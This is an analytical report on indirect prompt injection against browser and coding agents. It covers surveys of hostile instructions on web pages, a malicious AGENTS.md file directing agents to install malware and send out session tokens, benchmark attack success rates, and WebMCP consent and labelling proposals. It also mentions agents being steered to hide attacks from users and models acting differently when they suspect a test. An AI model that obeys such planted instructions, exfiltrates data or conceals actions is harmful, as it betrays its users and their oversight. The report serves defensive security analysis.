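This support is fairly thin. Google doesn't report how many malicious cases it started with, or whether it counted pages or sites. The difference matters because one site can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, one host had 540 pages with identical instructions to treat the site as the authoritative source on its subject. Common Crawl also collects a different set of pages each month, so some of the rise could come from changes in which pages it collected.

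Nakibly and Babo measured a steeper rise on GitHub, where texts aimed at AI went from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and code proposals over four months. Their figures don't show a rise in attacks, because two thirds of all the texts they found were harmless messages that projects left for their own agents, and the number of these messages grew fivefold.

Khodayari and colleagues checked Internet Archive copies of the pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The practice is therefore not especially new, but this method can't measure its growth because it misses pages whose owners removed their injections before October 2025.

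Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks. An increase in attacks is plausible, especially now that agents can spend money and use people's accounts, but these surveys don't establish how large it is.

### Evidence that an agent obeyed

A malicious instruction on a page doesn't prove that any agent complied with it, only that somebody wanted to influence one. Sewani describes the attacks as ending in a real-world action, but his ten cases consist only of the text on the pages. Unit 42 is more careful about its advertising case and knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

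Two of the survey teams later tested the instructions on models. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, 13 models complied in under 2% of runs. Nakibly and Babo replayed the GitHub attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. These experiments used text from real attacks, but they can't show what happened when live agents read it.

The closest thing to a confirmed case involves coding agents, which treat files named `AGENTS.md` as standing instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security, a research firm, found a malicious `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to a user's accounts. The firm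 claims it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

Forever Security later got both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code to follow the file's instructions. But it couldn't determine how the file had reached the folder and only assumes that a compromised website put it there. TechRadar's account doesn't make clear whether the customer's own agent had acted on the instructions before the firm found them.

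Confirmed cases may be scarce partly because successful attacks are hard to detect. In the kettle example, the marketplace's records would show a customer sending a message to a seller. The agent's developer or user could trace that message to the review only by checking the agent's log.

### Attacks through WebMCP definitions

None of these surveys or incident reports describes an attack through a WebMCP tool definition outside a test. Lee and colleagues showed in their own test environment that such attacks can work.

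In MCP, tool poisoning seems to have spread beyond demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security studied 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. The company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. The study doesn't cover tools on web pages.

The lack of reported WebMCP cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Khodayari and colleagues used an archive from October 2025, and Google's latest scan was from February 2026, four months before Chrome's origin trial began, so neither could have found many WebMCP attacks even if attackers had been eager to start.

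A newer crawl could miss them too. Most WebMCP tools appear only when a page's JavaScript runs, so a crawler that only saves the HTML may miss their descriptions. Searching for familiar phrases would also overlook descriptions that falsely present a tool as a required step, the most successful kind in tests by Lee and colleagues. As Khodayari and colleagues point out, a hostile site can also show its instructions only to particular agents and serve everyone else a harmless page.

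A better search would involve opening pages in a browser with WebMCP switched on, recording every tool definition, and repeating this with different agents and on pages behind a login. It would still find hostile definitions only on the pages visited, and it couldn't show whether an agent had followed one.

Attackers may also have had little reason so far to attack through tools. Search Engine Journal notes that most websites offer no tools, and few finished products can call the ones that exist. An attacker can currently reach more browser agents by putting instructions in ordinary page text.

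## How often agents obey injected instructions

Researchers measure how often agents obey injected instructions by planting the instructions themselves, exposing an agent to them many times and reporting the attack success rate. In 2026, the reported rates for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ranged from zero to 100%.

### What the percentage measures

Suppose a tester reports a 5% success rate for the kettle review, which contains an instruction for shopping agents to send the user's address to the attacker's shop. That rate depends heavily on how the tester set up the experiment.

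How often an agent obeys depends partly on the attacker's goal. An agent that would never send an address to a stranger might still recommend the stranger's shop. The measured rate also depends on what the tester counts as a success. If the agent types the address into a message but never sends it, the attack counts as a success only if the tester includes unfinished actions.

The attack used in a test can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack uses the same texts for every model, which makes models easy to compare, but developers can train against a known list. An adaptive attacker revises the text based on how the agent responds. Results also depend on whether the tester runs the model alone or with the product's safeguards, such as a filter for injected instructions.

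The kind of task can matter more than any of these. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

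### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success, and each attempt is independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1% across 100 tasks. If the rate is 1% on every task, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on any one of them has the 63% chance just calculated. But if the agent always obeys on one task and never on the other 99, the average is still 1%, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

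Such differences between tasks make the formula overestimate the risk. It can underestimate the risk when an attacker learns from each failure and improves later attempts. A developer who notices the failures and blocks the attacker lowers the risk again.

Anthropic's published results allow a rough check. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from an Anthropic passage quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

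| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
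| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, although the last gap is small enough that rounding could explain most of it. The clearest evidence that attempts are not independent is Opus 4.5's 63% rate at 100 attempts, which matches the earlier example only by coincidence. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Users whose tasks resemble the scenarios that are harder to attack would face less risk, but they have no simple way to tell which scenarios those are.

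### What developers report

Developers publish most of their figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply calls the model more resistant than its predecessor.

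The numbers for Opus 5 are therefore a rough guide to Opus 5.5 on the same tests. The browser results without safeguards come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The 0% result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It must have been measured with safeguards, since the same model scored 3.70% without them. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

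| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's injection tests | — | — | Similar to Opus 5 or lower |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | — | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | — | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's browser test | — | Off | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's browser test | — | Off | 29.7% |
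| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | — | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | — | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | — | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | — | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | — | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 series | No published injection test by June 2026 | — | — | — |

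The three browser results without safeguards can be compared with one another, as can the three results on Gray Swan's set of 1,130 attacks. The two results on the set of 1,810 can also be compared, though OpenAI specifies safeguards only for Astra.

Comparing scores across the two Gray Swan sets is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other, so the second set or its setup was probably harder. Opus 5 still looks more resistant than Astra, though this is an inference from two different tests. Astra's 8.5% is more than four times Opus 5's 2.0%, while Sol's higher score is only 1.35 times its lower one.

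According to TechFeed, the smaller benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Anthropic used it to replace an older benchmark on which its models had near-perfect scores.

Astra improved more on OpenAI's internal test than on Gray Swan's. The share of attacks it resisted on the internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about eighteen times rarer, compared with about three times rarer on the Gray Swan set. The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's evaluations for the internal test, so Astra may have learned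 to resist that attacker in particular.

OpenAI also gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none, although Astra engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI kept revising this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate doesn't represent ordinary browsing.

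The table has no figure for Google. VentureBeat compared what the large developers had published and found no injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 series. The available figures for Gemini come from outside tests.

### Competitions and outside benchmarks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these, a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for prizes worth $40,000 in total. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

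Each scenario gave the attacker one place to write, such as an email, a review returned by a tool, or an advertisement on a page. The attacker could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. The action was usually close to the agent's real task. For example, the attacker had to get an agent sorting emails to mark a notice about an important contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to get the agent to hide the attack from the user in its final reply.

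All 13 models tested obeyed injected instructions at least some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

These rates are shares of all attempts, including the many that participants abandoned. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. The second figure is higher partly because participants saw the agent's response first and could submit the attacks that seemed to have worked.

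Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the agent's conversation. They are right about the attackers' knowledge, but an average over everyone's attempts, including the clumsy ones, is not an upper bound on what the most skilled participant could achieve. They note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The competition also isn't fully independent of the developers, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

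A second benchmark, LivePI, covers newer models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard page, lists overall success rates from May 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 10.7%
- Kimi K2.5: 16.6%
- GPT-5.3-Codex: 27.2%
- GLM-5: 27.8%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.6%

Opus 4.6 is seriously vulnerable to attacks placed in a group chat, despite its average attack success rate of 10.7%. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* reports that these attacks succeeded every time against all five models, including Opus 4.6. There were only 15 cases, so the true rate could be somewhat lower.

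### Are newer models nearly immune?

Most of the evidence for near-immunity comes from Opus 5. The Decoder's article reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is nearly immune to injection in the company's own software, and supports it with a result of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The success rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and from 17.8% to 4.30% with thinking off. Thinking seems to have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable, as reasoning did for the Qwen3 models in MCPTox, but not Opus 5.

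Newer models have not improved steadily, however. Anthropic's page on its defences gives browser figures from November 2025 in which Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were both at 13.8% without safeguards. On Gray Swan's smaller set, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level, at 20.8% and 20.0%; Astra later did much better, but on the larger set. In the browser test, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 differed about thirtyfold, even though they come from the same company and the same numbered generation.

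A model's size or price may also affect how often it obeys injected instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly in graphical interfaces, which many browser agents use.

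Finding no vulnerable scenarios among 129 doesn't rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If 1% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of that size would have more than a one-in-four chance of containing none. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of future attacks.

Models may also behave differently outside a test. Anthropic's newest models, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The concern applies less to Opus 5, which voiced such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos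 5.

"Nearly immune" is thus a reasonable description of Opus 5 with its safeguards on one browser test, but not of newer models in general. Attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, even though its developer had switched safeguards on.

### Determined attackers and busy pages

A low average success rate is less reassuring when an attacker has time to prepare. The attacker can often obtain the same agent that the victim uses, try many texts on it in private, and publish only the one that works best. That text could succeed far more often than the average text tried, although it may not work again on the victim's agent.

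The Gray Swan benchmarks capture only part of this. Dziemian and colleagues built their benchmark from attacks that had succeeded in the competition, so its attacks are stronger than random guesses. But they don't adapt to the model being tested, so the benchmark can't show how well a patient attacker would do after studying a new model's replies.

For a busy page, the useful measure is the expected number of victims, which is agent visits multiplied by the success rate. At 0.2%, the rate for one attempt against Opus 5, a page read by 100,000 agents would yield about 200 successes. This holds even if the visits aren't independent. If all the agents run the same model, a given text may fail against nearly all of them or succeed against many, but the average over many different texts would still be about 200.

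The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, so the success rate of any particular text may be higher or lower. A text that works on 10% of visits would succeed 10,000 times on the same page, and an attacker who can test texts in advance will look for one like that.

Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models. They also published 95 attacks that had worked against the open model Qwen but failed against every closed model tested.

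### Could a better model ever be enough?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. SuperAlign goes further in an article about the Opus 4.6 results, advising readers to assume that agents will eventually follow a malicious instruction if the attacker is patient.

In the same results, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding environment. Repeating an attack therefore doesn't always work, although a later attempt might still have succeeded. Even in the graphical interface, with safeguards on, more than 40% of the cases remained unbroken after 200 attempts.

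A language model has no hard boundary between instructions and other text, so testing can show that successful attacks are rare but not that they are impossible. If a page has enough visitors, even a rare failure will affect someone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. If the worst an injected instruction can do is make an agent recommend the wrong kettle, one success in 500 attempts may be tolerable, and a better model could well be enough. The same rate would be unacceptable for an agent that can empty a bank account. The claim that no improvement in models can be enough is therefore true if "enough" means a guarantee, but too strong if it means little expected harm. Reducing the success rate tenfold would still spare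 nine out of ten victims, as long as attackers don't respond with more effective injections.

### Tool definitions are a different test

Nearly all the figures in this section come from attacks in material the agent reads during its task. In the Gray Swan competition, the hostile text was in tool results, files and pages. Participants could see which tools the agent had used, but they couldn't edit the tool definitions or see them in full. OpenAI describes its indirect attacks as instructions in third-party content, and LivePI's group-chat attacks arrive as messages.

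The main tests of tool definitions are the MCP and WebMCP experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. A smaller test, Lateos' *GPT-5 Nano Vulnerability test results you should know before deploying* (2026), covers 21 classes of attack with ten cases in each. GPT-5 Nano strongly resisted what Lateos calls surface-level attacks but was susceptible to poisoned MCP tool descriptions. Because the test used so few cases and one small model, it only weakly suggests that resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

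Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in Anthropic's coding test, but the main description attack by Lee and colleagues succeeded against it 38% of the time. The two experiments differed in almost every respect, though, and a tool that claims to be a required step is easier to mistake for normal work than an obviously harmful command.

Injected instructions can also work less well in tool descriptions than in tool results. Those that Wang and colleagues moved from results into descriptions almost never worked there. Likewise, a description that succeeds may depend on a pretext that would make little sense in a review.

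Training models to ignore injected instructions will probably carry over only partly to tool definitions. A model can learn to ignore nearly every instruction in a customer's review, because a shopper's agent seldom needs to follow one, but it needs the legitimate instructions in tool definitions to use the site.

A better experiment would test one current model on the same task against an attacker with the same harmful goal, placing the attacker's text sometimes in a tool definition and sometimes in a tool result. The best wording differs between the two, so attackers would need equal time to adapt their text to each. Until developers report such results, a 0% attack success rate on web pages is weak evidence that their agents can resist a poisoned tool definition.

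## Which agents may act, and when the user is asked

No current model resists every injected instruction, so agent developers need limits that still hold when the model follows one. For example, they can make the agent stop and ask the user for permission. How much this protects the user depends on how specific the question is. Someone who lets an agent "use this website" has agreed to far more than someone who approves one payment to a named airline.

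WebMCP doesn't yet have a finished system for asking users for permission. According to W3C TAG, Marcos Cáceres, a W3C reviewer, said in September 2026 that the permission layer was still missing and that the people working on the proposal knew it. The parts of that layer under discussion address separate problems.

| Proposal | What it would decide | Status in the draft | Status in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
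| Agent allowlist (issue 116) | Which agents can use a tool | Postponed in March 2026 | A registered tool is open to agents generally |
| Approval for each site | Whether an agent may work on a site at all | Not specified | Left to the agent |
| Permission by kind of action (issue 44) | Which actions always need consent | No agreed mechanism | Consent still under discussion |
| `readOnlyHint` | Which calls might go ahead without a request | Included | Available |
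| `consequentialHint` (issue 176) | Which calls deserve a request | Debated in May 2026, since added | Recommended to sites |
| `requestUserInteraction` | How a page can ask the user during a call | Included, with more design work agreed | Mentioned under next steps |

### Which agents can reach the tools

Suppose a travel site runs a chat assistant on its own page. A visitor also uses the browser's built-in agent and an extension that compares prices using its own AI model. All three can find the site's tools. The site's developers might want only their own assistant to change bookings, because they have tested it and know nothing about the other two.

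Anssi Kostiainen, who chairs the community group, opened issue 116 to collect reasons for an *allowlist*, a list of the agents that may use a tool. According to the W3C minutes, Farolino described two designs at the meeting of 5 March 2026. A site could register a tool for particular agents, or the browser could keep one list of tools that every agent sees. Sagar thought it was too early to decide which agents should get which tools. The participants chose the single list, designed so that browsers could later filter it for each agent.

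Walderman suggested that a site should not offer a tool for an action it doesn't want the browser's agent to take. The site's own assistant could still call the function directly. But an agent that can click could still use the button for that action.

An allowlist would have the same gap, and it would also need a reliable way to identify agents. More importantly, the site chooses which agents to allow. An honest travel site could use an allowlist to keep unfamiliar agents away from its bookings, but a hostile site would admit every agent.

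*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes another way for website owners to state their wishes, a file named `agent-permissions.json`. It compares the file to `robots.txt`, which lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. The proposal aims to preserve owners' autonomy while making agents' behaviour more predictable. Like an allowlist, the file is addressed to agents and doesn't prompt the user.

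The WebMCP project tracks extension access separately, in issue 74. The draft puts an agent in an extension in the same class as one built into the browser. The user therefore makes the main decision about an extension when they install it and let it read certain sites, possibly months before any of those sites offers a tool.

In December 2025, Walderman warned that an extension might skip consent checks that a browser's own agent would show, according to the W3C minutes. Hofmann replied that the specification could require consent, using the word "MUST". James Garbutt, another participant, pointed out that an agent can already inject code into a page and do as much damage as a tool could. Walderman agreed that someone can always write a script to get around the rules, but he thought the browser could still protect the large majority who use it normally.

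Walderman's answer is reasonable, but a "MUST" in a specification binds only developers who choose to follow it. Google has a more practical means of control because it decides what the Chrome Web Store carries. In its advice to agent developers, Chrome for Developers says it may update the store's policies as it learns more about agents in extensions.

Two permitted agents can also interfere with each other. Without coordination, the browser's agent could call the checkout tool while the site's assistant is still helping the customer compare hotels. Yoav Weiss proposed that agents negotiate for control of a page (issue 118), and the group considered a lock like the one that lets a game capture the mouse pointer. Farolino thought that blocking every other agent while one is working would be too heavy-handed.

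### What the user approves

Alex Nahas faced the question of consent early because his MCP-B extension connected automatically to any page that offered tools, so a site that opened through a pop-up or redirect could reach the agent before the user had decided anything. In September 2025, *Known Security Issues With WebMCP* (Nahas, 2025) proposed naming the website and asking the user whether they trusted it to connect. The user would see the full list of tools, could switch individual tools off, and would get a warning if new ones appeared later. With WebMCP, warnings about new tools would be too frequent to help, because honest sites' tools change so often.

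Nahas also wanted users to be able to give an agent fewer rights than they have themselves, such as letting it read their orders but not cancel them. MCP users can often do this when they connect a service, because the login process lets them grant limited access. With WebMCP's shared login, the server has no basis for giving the agent fewer rights than the user. Nahas suggested a form of delegated login that would mark the agent's actions as its own. This would also make it easier to find out who had cancelled an order.

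A user could instead approve one agent on one site. For example, someone may trust the browser's agent on their bank's site but not a shopping extension. An agent that stores its own approvals already works this way, because those approvals don't apply to other agents. If the browser stored approvals for all agents, it would have to tell the agents apart, which is part of the problem the group postponed in March. In its advice to sites, Chrome for Developers describes consent management across parties as an ongoing discussion.

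Sagar's issue 44 concerns permission for kinds of action. Some actions, such as deleting data, would probably always need consent, whichever site offered them. Victor Huang said at the December meeting that this would resemble a normal browser permission but be more fine-grained, depending on the tools a site wanted to offer. He also pointed out the main difficulty, which is that sites add their tools while the page is running and nothing checks them.

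If a user refuses a site access to the camera, the browser can enforce the refusal because it controls the camera, but it has no such control over spending. A function named `update_trip` might save a note or charge a card, and the browser can't tell which from the definition. A permission for "spending money" would therefore depend on someone classifying the tools correctly.

In November 2025, the group decided that it needed a threat model, an account of who might attack and how, before it could settle the browser's role in consent. In May 2026, Hofmann reported that there was still no draft of a formal one, according to the W3C minutes.

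### Labels from the party under suspicion

WebMCP currently lets each site classify its own tools. According to *WebMCP*, a third-party summary of the interface, a site can set `consequentialHint` as well as `readOnlyHint`, to mark a tool that commits the user to something significant or irreversible, such as a booking, a payment or a deletion.

An agent that asks the user before running any tool without `readOnlyHint` will ask unnecessarily when a site leaves that label off a read-only tool. If the agent instead asks only about tools marked `consequentialHint`, it can make a payment without the user's approval when a site leaves that label off the payment tool.

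Hofmann proposed the second label in issue 176 because `readOnlyHint` only distinguishes reading from writing. People learn to use software partly by trying things and undoing them, and he wanted agents to be able to do the same. The group then had trouble deciding which actions count as reversible. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but a calendar event that invites other people is harder to classify, because the user can delete the event after the guests may already have seen the invitation. Hofmann considered a label for actions that other people would notice. The group resolved at its May meeting to identify use cases for such hints, and by September Google was telling sites to use `consequentialHint`.

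Farolino had suggested putting this information in the tool's description, where a site could explain, for instance, that a meeting slot would be hard to get back. Hofmann objected that the labels were meant for the agent's ordinary code, not the model. That code can read a yes-or-no label and follow a fixed rule, such as hiding certain tools in situations where the agent's developers trust the model less. Huang gave the example of a research agent that drops every tool without `readOnlyHint`.

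The best argument for the labels is that a malicious review can influence the model's reasoning but can't change the label that the shop's developers put on the payment tool. If the agent's code always stops at that label, the user is asked to approve the payment even when the review has misled the model. This is a good argument when the site itself is honest.

The argument fails if the site is hostile, because the site writes the labels. WebKit's statement of opposition, quoted on hidde.blog, cites the specification's caveat that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." Victor Huang (victorhuangwq) acknowledges the consequence in *Add security and privacy questionnaire*, a draft questionnaire for privacy and security reviewers, where he lists skipping a confirmation step as a possible effect of `readOnlyHint`.

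Google tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` label clearly indicates otherwise. It also tells sites to set `readOnlyHint` so that agents can better decide when to ask the user. The recommendations are compatible if the only worry is a careless site, since a missing label then leads to extra requests to the user but no harm.

They don't protect the user from a dishonest site, which can always satisfy the exception. The mention of the description makes this worse, because an agent that followed the advice literally could skip a confirmation based on a sentence in a free-text field. The same page warns agent developers about malicious text in that field.

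A better rule would treat the two labels differently. An agent could always believe a site that calls its own tool consequential, because a false claim would lead only to needless requests. It could ignore `readOnlyHint` on sites the user has no particular reason to trust. The user would then get more requests on unfamiliar sites, most of which are honest.

Adding more labels, however detailed, would not remove the problem, because an agent would still need a reason to believe whoever wrote them. In March 2026 the MCP project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), listed five open proposals for new labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI proposed one of these, for marking trust and sensitivity, after they found gaps while running MCP in production.

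### A trip that takes twelve calls

An example makes the differences between these models easier to see. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip through one travel site, and this takes twelve tool calls. Six read information, such as flight times and cancellation terms. Four make changes the user can reverse, such as holding a fare or choosing a seat. The last two pay for the flight and the hotel.

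The table shows how many times the agent asks the user under four rules. In the third column, the site puts `readOnlyHint` on the hotel payment and leaves off `consequentialHint`. In the last column, the site uses no labels.

| When the agent asks | Accurate labels | Hotel payment mislabelled | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the site | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before every call | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Before calls without `readOnlyHint` | 6 | 5 | 12 |
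| Before calls with `consequentialHint` | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both label-based rules miss the mislabelled payment. The last rule would still have caught it if the site had left `consequentialHint` beside the false `readOnlyHint`, so an agent should treat contradictory labels as a reason to ask the user.

With approval for the whole site, the user isn't asked about the payment either, but the false label isn't the reason. The user is asked once per site, before the agent has found a flight or a price, and that answer covers everything the agent does there afterwards, including paying. If the trip involved three separate sites, the user would get three requests, none of them about a payment.

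The user is certain to be asked about the hotel payment only if the agent asks for approval before every call. Even then, the user might approve the payment without much thought if the request described the tool as read-only. Ten of the twelve requests would also be about harmless steps.

With accurate labels, the last rule looks by far the best, because both of its requests to the user concern money. But it is also the only one of the four whose requests can fall to zero through neglect, without any deception. If a site's developers had never heard of `consequentialHint`, both payments would go through without the user being asked.

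An agent can also decide for itself which calls are important, using the tool's name, its arguments and the earlier conversation. If it judged them correctly, it would ask the user about both payments, whatever their labels. But it would rely on the same model that a hostile description might have misled, and on names such as `finalizeCart`, which can be unclear even on an honest site.

### Who shows the request

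The agent, the browser and the page could each ask the user for approval, and each has information that the others lack. The agent has the user's original request, the browser has the tool's origin, and the page has the details of what its function does and how much it will charge.

If the agent asks the user for approval, it can compare the call with the user's request. But it may not have the price, because the call to the payment tool could contain only a booking number. Any price the agent displays came from the site, through either an earlier tool result or the page.

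One concern in the discussion of issue 44 was that users may trust a request more when the browser displays it, because they expect a browser's own windows to be trustworthy. To explain what a tool does, the browser would probably have to show the name or description that the site wrote, and a malicious site could exploit this to make its words look official. Hofmann argued at the December meeting that web specifications should not prescribe a particular display, and that the design should not give sites anything they could abuse.

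A page can ask the user for input with `requestUserInteraction`. The page pauses while the tool's function is running, gets the input, and then continues. In Walderman's example, an agent calls a tool to order a product. A checkout form appears during the call, the user fills it in, and the agent receives only the final result of that single call.

This suits an honest site. The shop can show the real total just before it charges the card, and a planted review can't alter the shop's form. But an agent that can also click buttons might press the shop's confirmation button itself. Benjamin VanderSloot, who speaks for Mozilla on WebMCP, wanted a guarantee that the user would always see such a request.

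He also pointed out that an abusive site could keep sending requests until the user gives in, and Walderman relayed a similar worry from Sagar. Huang objected for a different reason, arguing that a user who has already settled a purchase with the agent shouldn't have to decide again just because the specification pushes developers towards a particular design.

Under the current arrangement, the user will quite likely be asked twice to approve one payment, because neither the agent nor the shop can rely on the other to ask. The group has discussed how to avoid this. One request could easily be dropped if either could trust the other to ask. But if the site is hostile, or the agent has obeyed a planted instruction, the seemingly redundant request may be the only one the user can trust.

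A page can't ask the user anything if the user isn't looking at it. Nahas raised this problem in issue 165 with programs such as Claude Desktop in mind, which might operate a browser out of the user's view. Cloudflare's remote browser lets the user take part through an embedded frame. Walderman suggested something closer to MCP's *elicitation*, in which a server tells the agent what information it needs and the agent asks the user. The group agreed in May to work out a concrete design. Structured requests like these might also make it easier for an agent to limit how often a site can interrupt the user.

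### Do people read the requests?

A permission request protects users only if they read it, and older research on phone apps is discouraging. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screens that Android showed users before they installed an app, which listed what the app could access. Only 17% of participants paid attention to these screens, both in a survey of 308 people and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

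Browser warnings have done better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in real use. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with about a third of Firefox's. People evidently don't dismiss every warning, and a warning's design and frequency seem to matter a good deal.

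An agent's request differs from both. A malware warning is rare and signals that something is wrong, whereas an agent asks for approval in the middle of a job the user gave it. Nearly every request is legitimate, so approving becomes a habit. In the trip example, a user who had just approved ten searches and seat changes would reasonably expect the eleventh request to be fine too.

The closest evidence on people supervising agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which can ask before each action or run without asking. New users let it run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

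Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be true of programmers, who can inspect the code and usually undo a mistake. It is less reassuring with a browser agent, because interrupting it after it has made a payment or sent a message doesn't undo either. The figures also come from the company that makes the product, and they don't show whether people read the requests they approved.

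Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the approval request leaves out important details. In the Cursor demonstration by Invariant Labs, the dialog hid most of the data the tool was about to send. A useful request about a payment would show the amount, the recipient and the site, and one about a message would show its full text and the destination address. The request should not rely on the site's own description for these details.

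All of this favours asking the user rarely, and only before actions they can't undo. The weakness of this policy is that somebody has to identify those actions correctly, which raises the problem with the labels again.

### What ChatGPT asks before it acts

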